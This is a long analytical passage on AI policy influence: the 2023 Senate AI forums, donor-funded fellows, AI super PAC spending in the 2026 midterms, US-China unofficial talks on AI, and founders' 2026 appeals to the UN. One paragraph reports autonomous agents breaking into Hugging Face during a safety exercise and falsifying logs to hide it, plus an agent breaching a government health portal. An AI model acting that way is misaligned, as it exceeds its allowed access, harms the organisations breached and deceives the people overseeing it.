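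The meeting was closed to the public, and each guest had three minutes to speak. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, cite an attendee who said that Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raised the risk to human existence. Microsoft supported requiring companies to get licences for advanced AI, while Arvind Krishna of IBM opposed it. There was broad support for some kind of independent assessment. According to Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, Musk told the senators to worry less about self-driving cars than about data centres big enough to be seen from space.

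Schumer asked who thought the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. He took this to mean that Congress had to act. But the senators learned almost nothing from the answer, because people who wanted strict licences could agree with people who wanted only a few light rules. They could have learned more by asking each company which rule it would accept even if the rule delayed its next product.

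The senators had no chance to ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that they just sat there, and Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Schumer had wanted an "unvarnished" conversation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims 'some consensus' on AI legislation* (2023). Privacy helped rivals propose compromises in the Track Two talks of the Cold War, but these executives were lobbying their own legislature, so the public had a stronger claim to hear them.

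Schumer and three colleagues held eight more forums. In May 2024 they published a "roadmap" that proposed $32 billion a year for AI research and left regulation to Senate committees. Fortune (2024) said the senators had "punted". The Washington Times (2024) traced the spending figure to a 2021 report by a commission that Schmidt had chaired, and said Congress had so far ignored that recommendation.

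*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the Senate's roadmap. IBM's Krishna praised it, but almost all civil society groups disliked it, and the heads of the AI Now Institute called the forums a "stalling tactic". That may be unfair to Schumer, since some Republican senators had said from the start that Congress wasn't ready to legislate. President Joe Biden acted sooner, in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House had been preparing the order since at least July, before the forums began. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

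### Donors pay for experts and staff

Donors also reached governments by funding a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The MacArthur Foundation gave only slightly more than that $97 million to the whole nuclear field between 2015 and 2020.

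Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, co-founded a research group on such risks in Cambridge and another, the Future of Life Institute, in the United States. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months.

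The most disputed spending was on people inside government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million for a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. American law lets non-profits pay the salaries of experts who work temporarily for Congress or a federal agency. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that there were more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators who ran the forums with Schumer had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

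David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the arrangement hid who was paying and that he wanted full disclosure. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the donors' interest in distant catastrophes would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. She also thought licences would protect the leading AI companies, with which the donors had close ties. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board.

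Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no policy goals and did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. But when it described the programme in 2022, it said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, while also valuing a range of views. Moskovitz said he would put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This largely answers the suspicion that he wanted to make money, but a donor with no financial interest can still have too much influence.

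There is little evidence that the fellows changed any law. Two of them attended the Senate forum, but the senators' offices said that fellows worked under senior staff, and Congress did not adopt licensing. Politico reported a better example of quiet persuasion by Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Alstott told contacts that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the contacts to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the draft was unfinished, and that donors had no influence on RAND's findings.

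Critics later cited a case more closely linked to an actual policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan then helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later supported. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that such fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

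Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Another of its articles, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), noted that national security hawks also wanted the chip limits, so Buchanan's presence in the White House does not show that a donor's money led to them.

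Both Zwetsloot and his critics blamed the government's dependence on donors partly on its shortage of technical staff. Someone had to explain AI to senators, and the obvious alternative to people funded by donors was the companies' lobbyists. A legislature that hired its own experts would depend less on both donors and lobbyists.

### Campaign money on both sides

Fellows and think tanks try to persuade officials, while campaign money can change how officials act without changing their views, because it affects whether they keep their seats.

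In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support politicians friendly to AI. The network wanted a single national law to override stricter state laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival organisation, Public First Action, which supports tighter rules.

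Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored a state law requiring AI companies to publish their safeguards and report incidents. Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic spent more than $15 million for and against him in a congressional primary, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Much of the advertising seems to have made him better known, but he lost in June 2026.

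Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) analysed their election filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to a summary in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

After the Democrats won both houses in November, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that the industry's super PACs had fallen flat and the pro-safety ones had won big. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, gives a more mixed picture:

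| Side | Spending | Result in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and allies | $27.9 million | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First and other groups for stricter rules | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |

Public First called Leading the Future's defeat in South Carolina "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But candidates on both sides mostly did as well as their parties, so the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Even the losing side may have frightened some politicians, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million for later elections.

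Individual donors spent far more than the AI groups. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Most of Musk's candidates lost. These donors had other interests too, so not all of this money should be counted as spending on AI policy.

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI law early in 2027, perhaps with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it. If it passes, voters will probably deserve more credit than the super PACs. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, although Hashim doubts that AI decided many races.

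### Who gains from strict rules

Critics suspect that founders exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to bring in strict rules that would keep out competitors. But Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that limits on frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not smaller ones.

Either can be right, depending on the rule. Suppose complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. If every AI company needs a licence, the rule favours the big company. If only those with the most powerful models need one, the small company pays nothing until it tries to build such a model. The leaders would still have some protection from new rivals, but most start-ups would be better off than under the first rule.

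The companies do not act as if strict rules would obviously make them richer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licences in 2023 because they looked "like picking winners". Altman had urged Congress to adopt licences, but two years later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was spending his own money to elect opponents of strict regulation. This does not prove that OpenAI had changed its position, but it suggests that at least one of its leaders expected strict rules to hurt the company. That weakens the theory that OpenAI wanted such rules to shut out rivals, and it makes Altman's request look less like a firm commitment.

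A company can also have a respectable reason to ask for rules. A developer that wants to test carefully but fears losing customers would gain from a rule that required every developer to test. OpenAI had no serious competitor when it spent six months testing GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Clifford told members of Parliament that the pressure to release the next version early would be very large.

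The warnings also differ a great deal in what they cost the speaker, and so in how convincing they are.

| Statement or action | Cost to the speaker | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Musk signs the letter for a six-month pause, March 2023 | Little | Time for his planned company to catch up with OpenAI |
| Company heads sign the extinction statement, May 2023 | Some alarming publicity | A reputation for powerful technology and candour |
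| Executives raise their hands in the Senate, September 2023 | None | Goodwill |
| Companies let British officials test new models | Staff time and some risk of delay | Free expert testing and good relations |
| Anthropic funds the campaign for stricter rules, 2026 | $40 million | Influence over the rules, and limits on rivals |
| An Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning, September 2026 | A job | Public attention |

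Musk's signature is especially weak evidence of his sincerity. The letter asked for a pause on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and he had no such model. By the time of the Bletchley summit, his new company, xAI, was releasing its first model to testers. GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) observed that he often warned of AI's risks to civilisation while investing in it. He may have believed the warnings, but an official could not tell that from his actions.

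Anthropic's $40 million was a real cost, so it is evidence that the company wanted the rules. It is weaker evidence of why, because companies often spend money on politics expecting to profit from it.

The researcher who resigned had less to gain. He wrote that his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (2026), and Democrats were demanding new regulation within days. Anthropic announced that same week that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, so the resignation was not the only cause of those demands. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but weaker evidence that he was right, because employees who think the danger is small have no reason to resign and tell the newspapers.

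## Since 2019: private visitors and unofficial talks between the United States and China on AI

American officials often answer warnings about AI by saying that if the United States slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up and the danger would remain. It therefore matters what Chinese leaders believe about the danger, and since 2019 a number of private individuals have gone to ask them about it or warn them.

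Elon Musk spent three days in China at the end of May 2023, visiting Tesla's factory in Shanghai and meeting senior officials. He said he spent much of his time with them discussing AI safety. He told them that a digital superintelligence, meaning an AI smarter than any human at anything, could take power from the Communist Party. "I think that resonated," he said in July, as quoted by Butts in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*.

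In a live audio discussion on Twitter, Musk told two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, that Beijing was willing to join an international framework for regulating AI. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he admitted to having "some vested interest in China" and that he had launched his own AI company that day. Gallagher chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. When Musk put China on "Team Humanity", according to Edgerton, Gallagher said he saw the Party as more on "Team Genocidal Communism". Gallagher also doubted that the warning would slow China's work on AI, even if its leaders took it to heart.

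Musk's warning to Beijing was much more believable than the reassurance he brought back to Washington. He had invested heavily in China, so its leaders had little reason to think he wished them harm, and he chose an argument about something they certainly cared about. Even so, he was about to start an AI company and stood to gain if Chinese competitors slowed down. When he returned, he would probably have spoken well of the Chinese government whatever he had heard, because Tesla needed its goodwill. Cyrus Eaton had vouched for Khrushchev in much the same way. Chinese officials, for their part, would have lost nothing by agreeing with an important investor that somebody should regulate AI.

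China's internet regulator published its first rules on generative AI the day after the Twitter discussion. The rules can't be credited to Musk, because the regulator had issued a draft in April, before his visit, and they mostly covered what chatbots may say.

### The guests Beijing chooses

President Xi Jinping received Bill Gates in June 2023 and called him the first American friend he had met in Beijing that year. Gates had come mainly to discuss health and development, the fields his foundation funds. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, followed in July at age 100. The South China Morning Post reported that his team had prepared the trip for months and that he went as a private citizen, not at Washington's request. The Chinese government had told Secretary of State Antony Blinken about Kissinger's plans in June.

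Kissinger met Xi, the senior diplomat Wang Yi and the defence minister, Li Shangfu. Blinken, the Treasury secretary and the president's climate envoy had also been to Beijing recently, but only Blinken had met Xi, according to Foreign Policy. Li had refused to meet the American defence secretary, and Chinese officials wanted the United States to lift the sanctions it had placed on him in 2018. The White House spokesman John Kirby called it "unfortunate that a private citizen can meet with the defense minister" when the government could not, according to Firstpost's *White House regrets Kissinger had better access in Beijing*.

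As Kirby's irritation indicates, Beijing could use its warm reception of Kissinger to show Washington what better relations might look like without giving up its demand about the sanctions. It could also raise the standing of Americans who shared its view of the relationship. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, said in The San Juan Daily Star's *Frustrated by Biden, China courts old friends like Kissinger* that the visit reflected Beijing's anxiety about how to persuade American elites to reduce their "strategic suppression of China". Voices like Kissinger's had become rare in Washington, and Xi said he hoped Kissinger and "other insightful Americans" would help to put relations back on track.

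Wang Yi made a similar request two years later to Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who has kept visiting China and worked with Kissinger on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Professor from Harvard University* (2025) records Wang's hope that "insightful people" would help Americans form "an objective and positive perception of China". The ministry's account does not mention AI. Allison may have raised it, but the Chinese government wanted to publicize other topics.

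A guest whom Beijing has picked for his sympathy can still be useful to people who want to warn China's leaders. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative" that would limit a capability as a trap. The Biden administration had just restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so an American official who said AI was dangerous would have struggled to convince them. Kissinger was easier to believe about the danger, as Kydd's first model would predict, though he was a poor choice to carry assurances back from Beijing.

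Kissinger talked about AI in Beijing, according to Newser's *Kissinger gets a warm welcome from Xi Jinping*, and that autumn he offered to coordinate the American side of unofficial talks. Little more than a month later, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. A tribute published by Peking University infers from the timing that Kissinger and Allison must have had a part in the decision. They may have, but tributes tend to be generous, and other people have claimed credit for the same decision.

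### Fourteen rounds with Tsinghua

The best-documented unofficial talks are between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, and the two teams first met that October. They had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

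Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said he and his colleagues were worried about an arms race. Each country was investing heavily in AI, and the two had almost no way to explain their intentions to each other. Meserole thought the two superpowers had first agreed on rules for nuclear weapons between themselves and the rules had then spread, and he hoped rules on AI might do the same.

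The teams met in third countries and published nothing about the talks for the first few years. They exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful ones covered how AI fails. If American planners believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand how often an AI system misidentifies a target, they will expect China to put such systems into service early and will be tempted to hurry their own. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the Americans, so both countries may rush out weapons that neither trusts. A memo showing that the other side's experts know about the failures removes one reason to hurry. It cannot show that the other side's generals listen to those experts, and Meserole did not name a weapon that anyone had delayed.

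Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford, wrote many of the scenarios the teams discussed. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At some meetings she put Americans and Chinese on the same team and had them try to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon from turning into a war. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, so each learned what the other feared.

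They spent years on a glossary that compared how each government's agencies used terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", without trying to agree on definitions. Xiao was encouraged by the example of the five official nuclear powers, which had needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

Funding for the talks came from the Berggruen Institute, which an investor founded, and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire. Forrest urged a rule of "no harm to citizens" in war at the public discussion, and he was one of three people who closed the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports nearly 40 participants at that round. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto chaired the session on how to rank AI risks, even though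 his employer has an obvious interest in which risks governments rank highest.

Private funding has had the clear advantage of not depending on elections. The unofficial dialogue on nuclear weapons that began in 2004 relied almost entirely on a Pentagon agency for money, as Pacific Forum (2024) explains. It stalled in 2019 when the Trump administration withdrew the funding, according to The Express Tribune. The AI talks started that year and have continued under three American administrations. Foundations can still lose interest, as MacArthur did in nuclear work.

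### Soldiers, companies and scientists

Several other groups hold talks on AI, and their participants and results differ a good deal.

| Talks | Who takes part | What has come of them |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua, since 2019 | Former officials, security and AI experts | Glossary, joint principles, papers |
| Military AI series, including Thailand in 2024 | Retired American officers and officials, Chinese experts | Proposed standards for testing AI weapons |
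| Shaikh Group, Geneva, 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Chinese state-backed institutions | Private policy proposals |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Public statements |
| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics, industry | Published consensus on the digital economy, October 2025 |
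| Concordia AI's visit to the United States, October 2026 | Chinese safety specialists, OpenAI and other companies | Briefings |

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, joined the military series around 2020. He and another former official described it in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). The Chinese participants preferred to discuss broad principles, so the Americans tried to show them that principles would not help in a crisis. In one exercise, an AI weapon from one imaginary country shoots down another country's plane and kills the pilot. The first country says it was an accident and blames the algorithm. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe this unless the country could show how it had tested the weapon and someone could investigate afterwards. They then drafted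 standards for testing and investigation.

In one uncomfortable exchange about error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75% safety would be enough and asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking. If a weapon has a 25% chance of causing an accident each time it is used, the chance of at least one accident over ten uses is 94%.

The American team saw Pentagon officials before the meeting in Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. The unnamed official said that a former official could also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that one had to hope the same thing happened on the Chinese side. He assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, as Pavlichenko had presumably done at Pugwash. He didn't mind, because he thought the Chinese government would get the message faster that way. But IAPS's *Topics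 for Track IIs* warns that participants might accidentally disclose what their country's AI can do as a weapon, which their government may have good reason to keep secret.

The companies met Chinese experts more discreetly. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported (in an article republished by Today Headline) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mostly on Middle Eastern conflicts, arranged the meetings with Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. One negotiator said that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

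The Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance did not take part either. This was a serious gap, because nobody on the Chinese side could have told engineers to adopt a model-testing method even if the participants had agreed on one. People involved said that their proposals contributed to the UN Security Council's discussion of AI in July 2023 and the Bletchley Park summit in November. There was time to influence the summit, but the Security Council met in the same month as the first Geneva session, so any contribution to its discussion must have been hurried.

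The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble Pugwash more closely than the other talks do because they bring together eminent scientists who then issue statements. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, is among the conveners. In late 2023 he and other Chinese scientists joined Western academics in warning that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" within decades. They wanted an international regulator and compulsory registration of advanced systems, and they wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. At a meeting in Beijing the following March, the scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

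No government adopted that programme, but the statements may have changed what people in China could respectably say. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that senior Chinese figures made safety a legitimate subject for policy, though still less important than economic growth, by appearing at Bletchley and signing a global statement on extinction. This modest effect is believable, as Soviet physicists had also needed to hear the case against missile defence from people whose judgement they respected before they could take it to their leaders.

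Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, has carried information in the other direction. In October 2026 its staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to explain China's approach to AI safety, and also met companies in New York and Washington. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia could tell them what Chinese researchers thought but had no mandate to say what the Chinese government would do.

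### The official meeting in Geneva

At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably" would not have been among the summit's results without Track Two. He said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is plausible, but the administration didn't need private experts to interest it in AI. It was already pressing for international norms on military AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

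The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, and the American delegation was large and hopeful. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, likewise says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* that the Americans took the task seriously and the Chinese, though courteous, "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

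Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in its talks with Tsinghua, blames poor preparation instead. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two delegations arrived with different ideas of its purpose. Sullivan offers a third explanation, that the Chinese were less convinced than the Americans that general AI was coming and so found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that the meeting produced no significant results, but that the delegations did identify risks that needed more work.

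These explanations are largely compatible. A Chinese diplomat who doubted that AI would escape human control, and who knew that American export controls were already hurting Chinese companies, would want to talk about the controls. Center may be right that this was the standard Chinese playbook, but it was also a predictable response to an agenda that offered Beijing little it wanted.

Participants in the unofficial talks could have predicted what surprised the American delegation in Geneva. Hass had noticed that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical than the Americans about whether general AI would arrive. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggested to him that Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as something that accumulates through experience, and that Chinese companies were busy with practical applications. Xiao said that new American sanctions made even the private talks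 harder. By the time of the Geneva meeting, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds of Track Two talks over more than four years. If the participants had been passing on what they learned, the American delegation should not have been so surprised.

Perhaps the warnings reached the delegation and it went ahead anyway, hoping that the presidents' agreement would matter more. Either way, this failure is harder to explain than a Chinese refusal to compromise. Private talks can't make a government change its position, but the other government should be able to learn that position from them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, still credit the Brookings talks with helping to lay the groundwork for the meeting.

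### Who made the nuclear statement possible

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the largest claim anyone has made for the unofficial talks on AI, Shanahan told KPBS that this was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

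The dates give him some support. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams agreed that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Schneider recalled that nuclear weapons had come up in the first scenarios. So Chinese experts with good official connections had discussed the principle privately and endorsed it at least seven months before Xi did. Colin Kahl, who led the American team after serving as a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said he was proud of the result. Forrest went further and traced it to the glossary, but the teams had agreed on the principle before they published the glossary in August.

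Sullivan gives a different account, in which the statement took more than a year of negotiation between the governments. The Chinese distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Xi had to accept a visible difference with Moscow. In the same article, Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but doesn't credit them with the statement, and he writes that there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments. Counting back from Lima, the negotiations would have begun around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier. Around the time of that summit, experts were already telling Breaking Defense that AI and nuclear weapons might be a point of agreement.

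Shanahan and Sullivan are each describing the importance of their own work. People who have spent years in Track Two talks would probably credit those talks whether or not they had made the difference, so Shanahan's account is only weak evidence that they did. The same applies to Sullivan's account of official diplomacy.

China's behaviour that autumn is better evidence. In September it had declined to endorse a document from an international conference in Seoul that also called for human control of nuclear weapons. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed, he would say only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Chinese leaders are unlikely to have changed their minds about the idea itself between September and November. They seem to have been willing to announce it beside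 the American president but not at a conference hosted by an American ally. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes the similar view that the two governments had negotiated the timing and context of the announcement. Neither government made its own policy conditional on the other's.

The phrase "only possible" overstates the role of private experts. They couldn't have settled the timing and context, because only governments could decide what Xi would say and when. The experts could make the principle familiar and show Chinese officials that Americans had not designed it as a trap. They probably did some of that, as the Pugwash scientists had with the sealed seismic stations.

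The statement also required little change. The United States had adopted the same rule for itself in 2022, and Sullivan admitted that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He valued the statement as "a breaking of the seal", which showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to build on it, but found that it wasn't particularly interested.

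Sarah Beran's story about floating ideas for renewed military contacts is a better example of transfer than the nuclear statement. She was the official who used the meetings, so she knew what the government had taken from them. The administration also had a specific proposal to test and an official channel to return to. However, Beran was not entirely disinterested, since she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track Two dialogues.

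### Two years without official talks

The governments did not hold another official meeting on AI for more than two years after Geneva, a gap that Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Unofficial talks continued, and Brookings and Tsinghua turned to the danger that terrorists and other groups might use AI, a topic that concerns both countries without embarrassing either. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told KPBS that several discussions she attended in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 were "very substantive", and that people could be candid because they didn't have to reach a public consensus.

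Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, had argued in China-US Focus a month after the Geneva meeting that talks led by private organisations would do more for security than official ones, because the two governments wanted such different things. The next two years tested this argument. Private experts could talk about almost anything, including subjects their governments were avoiding. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, says governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of them. Participants can therefore explore ideas safely, but their governments can also ignore the results without risk.

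Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration paid less attention to the talks than earlier administrations had. Scott Kennedy, who runs his own Track Two talks, said that such talks don't fill the "vacuum" in leadership.

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos had renewed interest in talks, much as the Cuban missile crisis had led to the direct line between Washington and Moscow.

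## 2026: AI company founders appeal to governments and the United Nations

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from general release because of what it could do in a cyberattack, and officials in Washington and Beijing took notice.

Governments had heard founders' warnings for years, but Anthropic's warning that its model was too dangerous to sell was more convincing. The company gave up sales to make it, and Britain's testing institute had checked the claim. The lost sales alone are only fair evidence, since calling a model too dangerous to sell also promotes the company that built it. The British test is stronger evidence because the testers had nothing to sell and could try the model themselves.

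Chinese officials also had reason to worry because an American company now had a tool that might find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and the company was unlikely to let Chinese engineers use it to find them first. The officials might have wanted talks because they feared the technology itself or the Americans who controlled it.

### Trump's visit to Beijing in May

President Trump paid a state visit to China from 13 to 15 May, the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). He and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing much the same danger in their private talks.

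Company executives travelled with Trump. Executives who join a president's trip usually have sales or factories to discuss, so their presence is weak evidence that they were involved in the agreement on AI.

OpenAI proposed an international AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, though the company had no mandate to offer this. Trump did not want an international body to govern AI, and Xi was unlikely to join one under American leadership. In July China launched its own organisation, with 29 member countries and no major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that it offered developing countries a share in AI instead of dependence on a few American companies.

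### Calls for a slower pace

That summer, one of the accidents that founders had warned about happened to another AI company. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and then falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

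In mid-September Altman and Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models when safety required it. Within a week, both of their companies had released new models, as ABC News noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). They may still have been sincere, because both had promised to slow down if they recognised a threat and may have judged these models safe, but such a promise requires no sacrifice from a company until it delays the company's work.

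### What the founders asked the Security Council to do

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei took their appeal to the UN Security Council, which had met on AI in 2023 and 2024. France convened the session, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appeared by video. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

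| Speaker | Main request to governments |
|---|---|
| Altman | Set international standards, report incidents quickly and accurately, and open secure channels for sharing them |
| Amodei | Ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, verify one another's commitments, agree on common tests, and alert one another to serious incidents |
| Delangue | Support open models and stop a few companies and countries from controlling AI |
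| Bengio | Reject the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, and agree on binding rules |

Altman told the Council that people could "lose control of the future to AI" if it developed too fast for them to understand or intervene. He also warned against letting any person, company or country use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. He said the biggest decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone".

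Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* describes Amodei's more definite plan. He wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as the ban on using AI for biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to evaluate frontier models and check one another's promises. He also wanted common tests for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of dangerous incidents.

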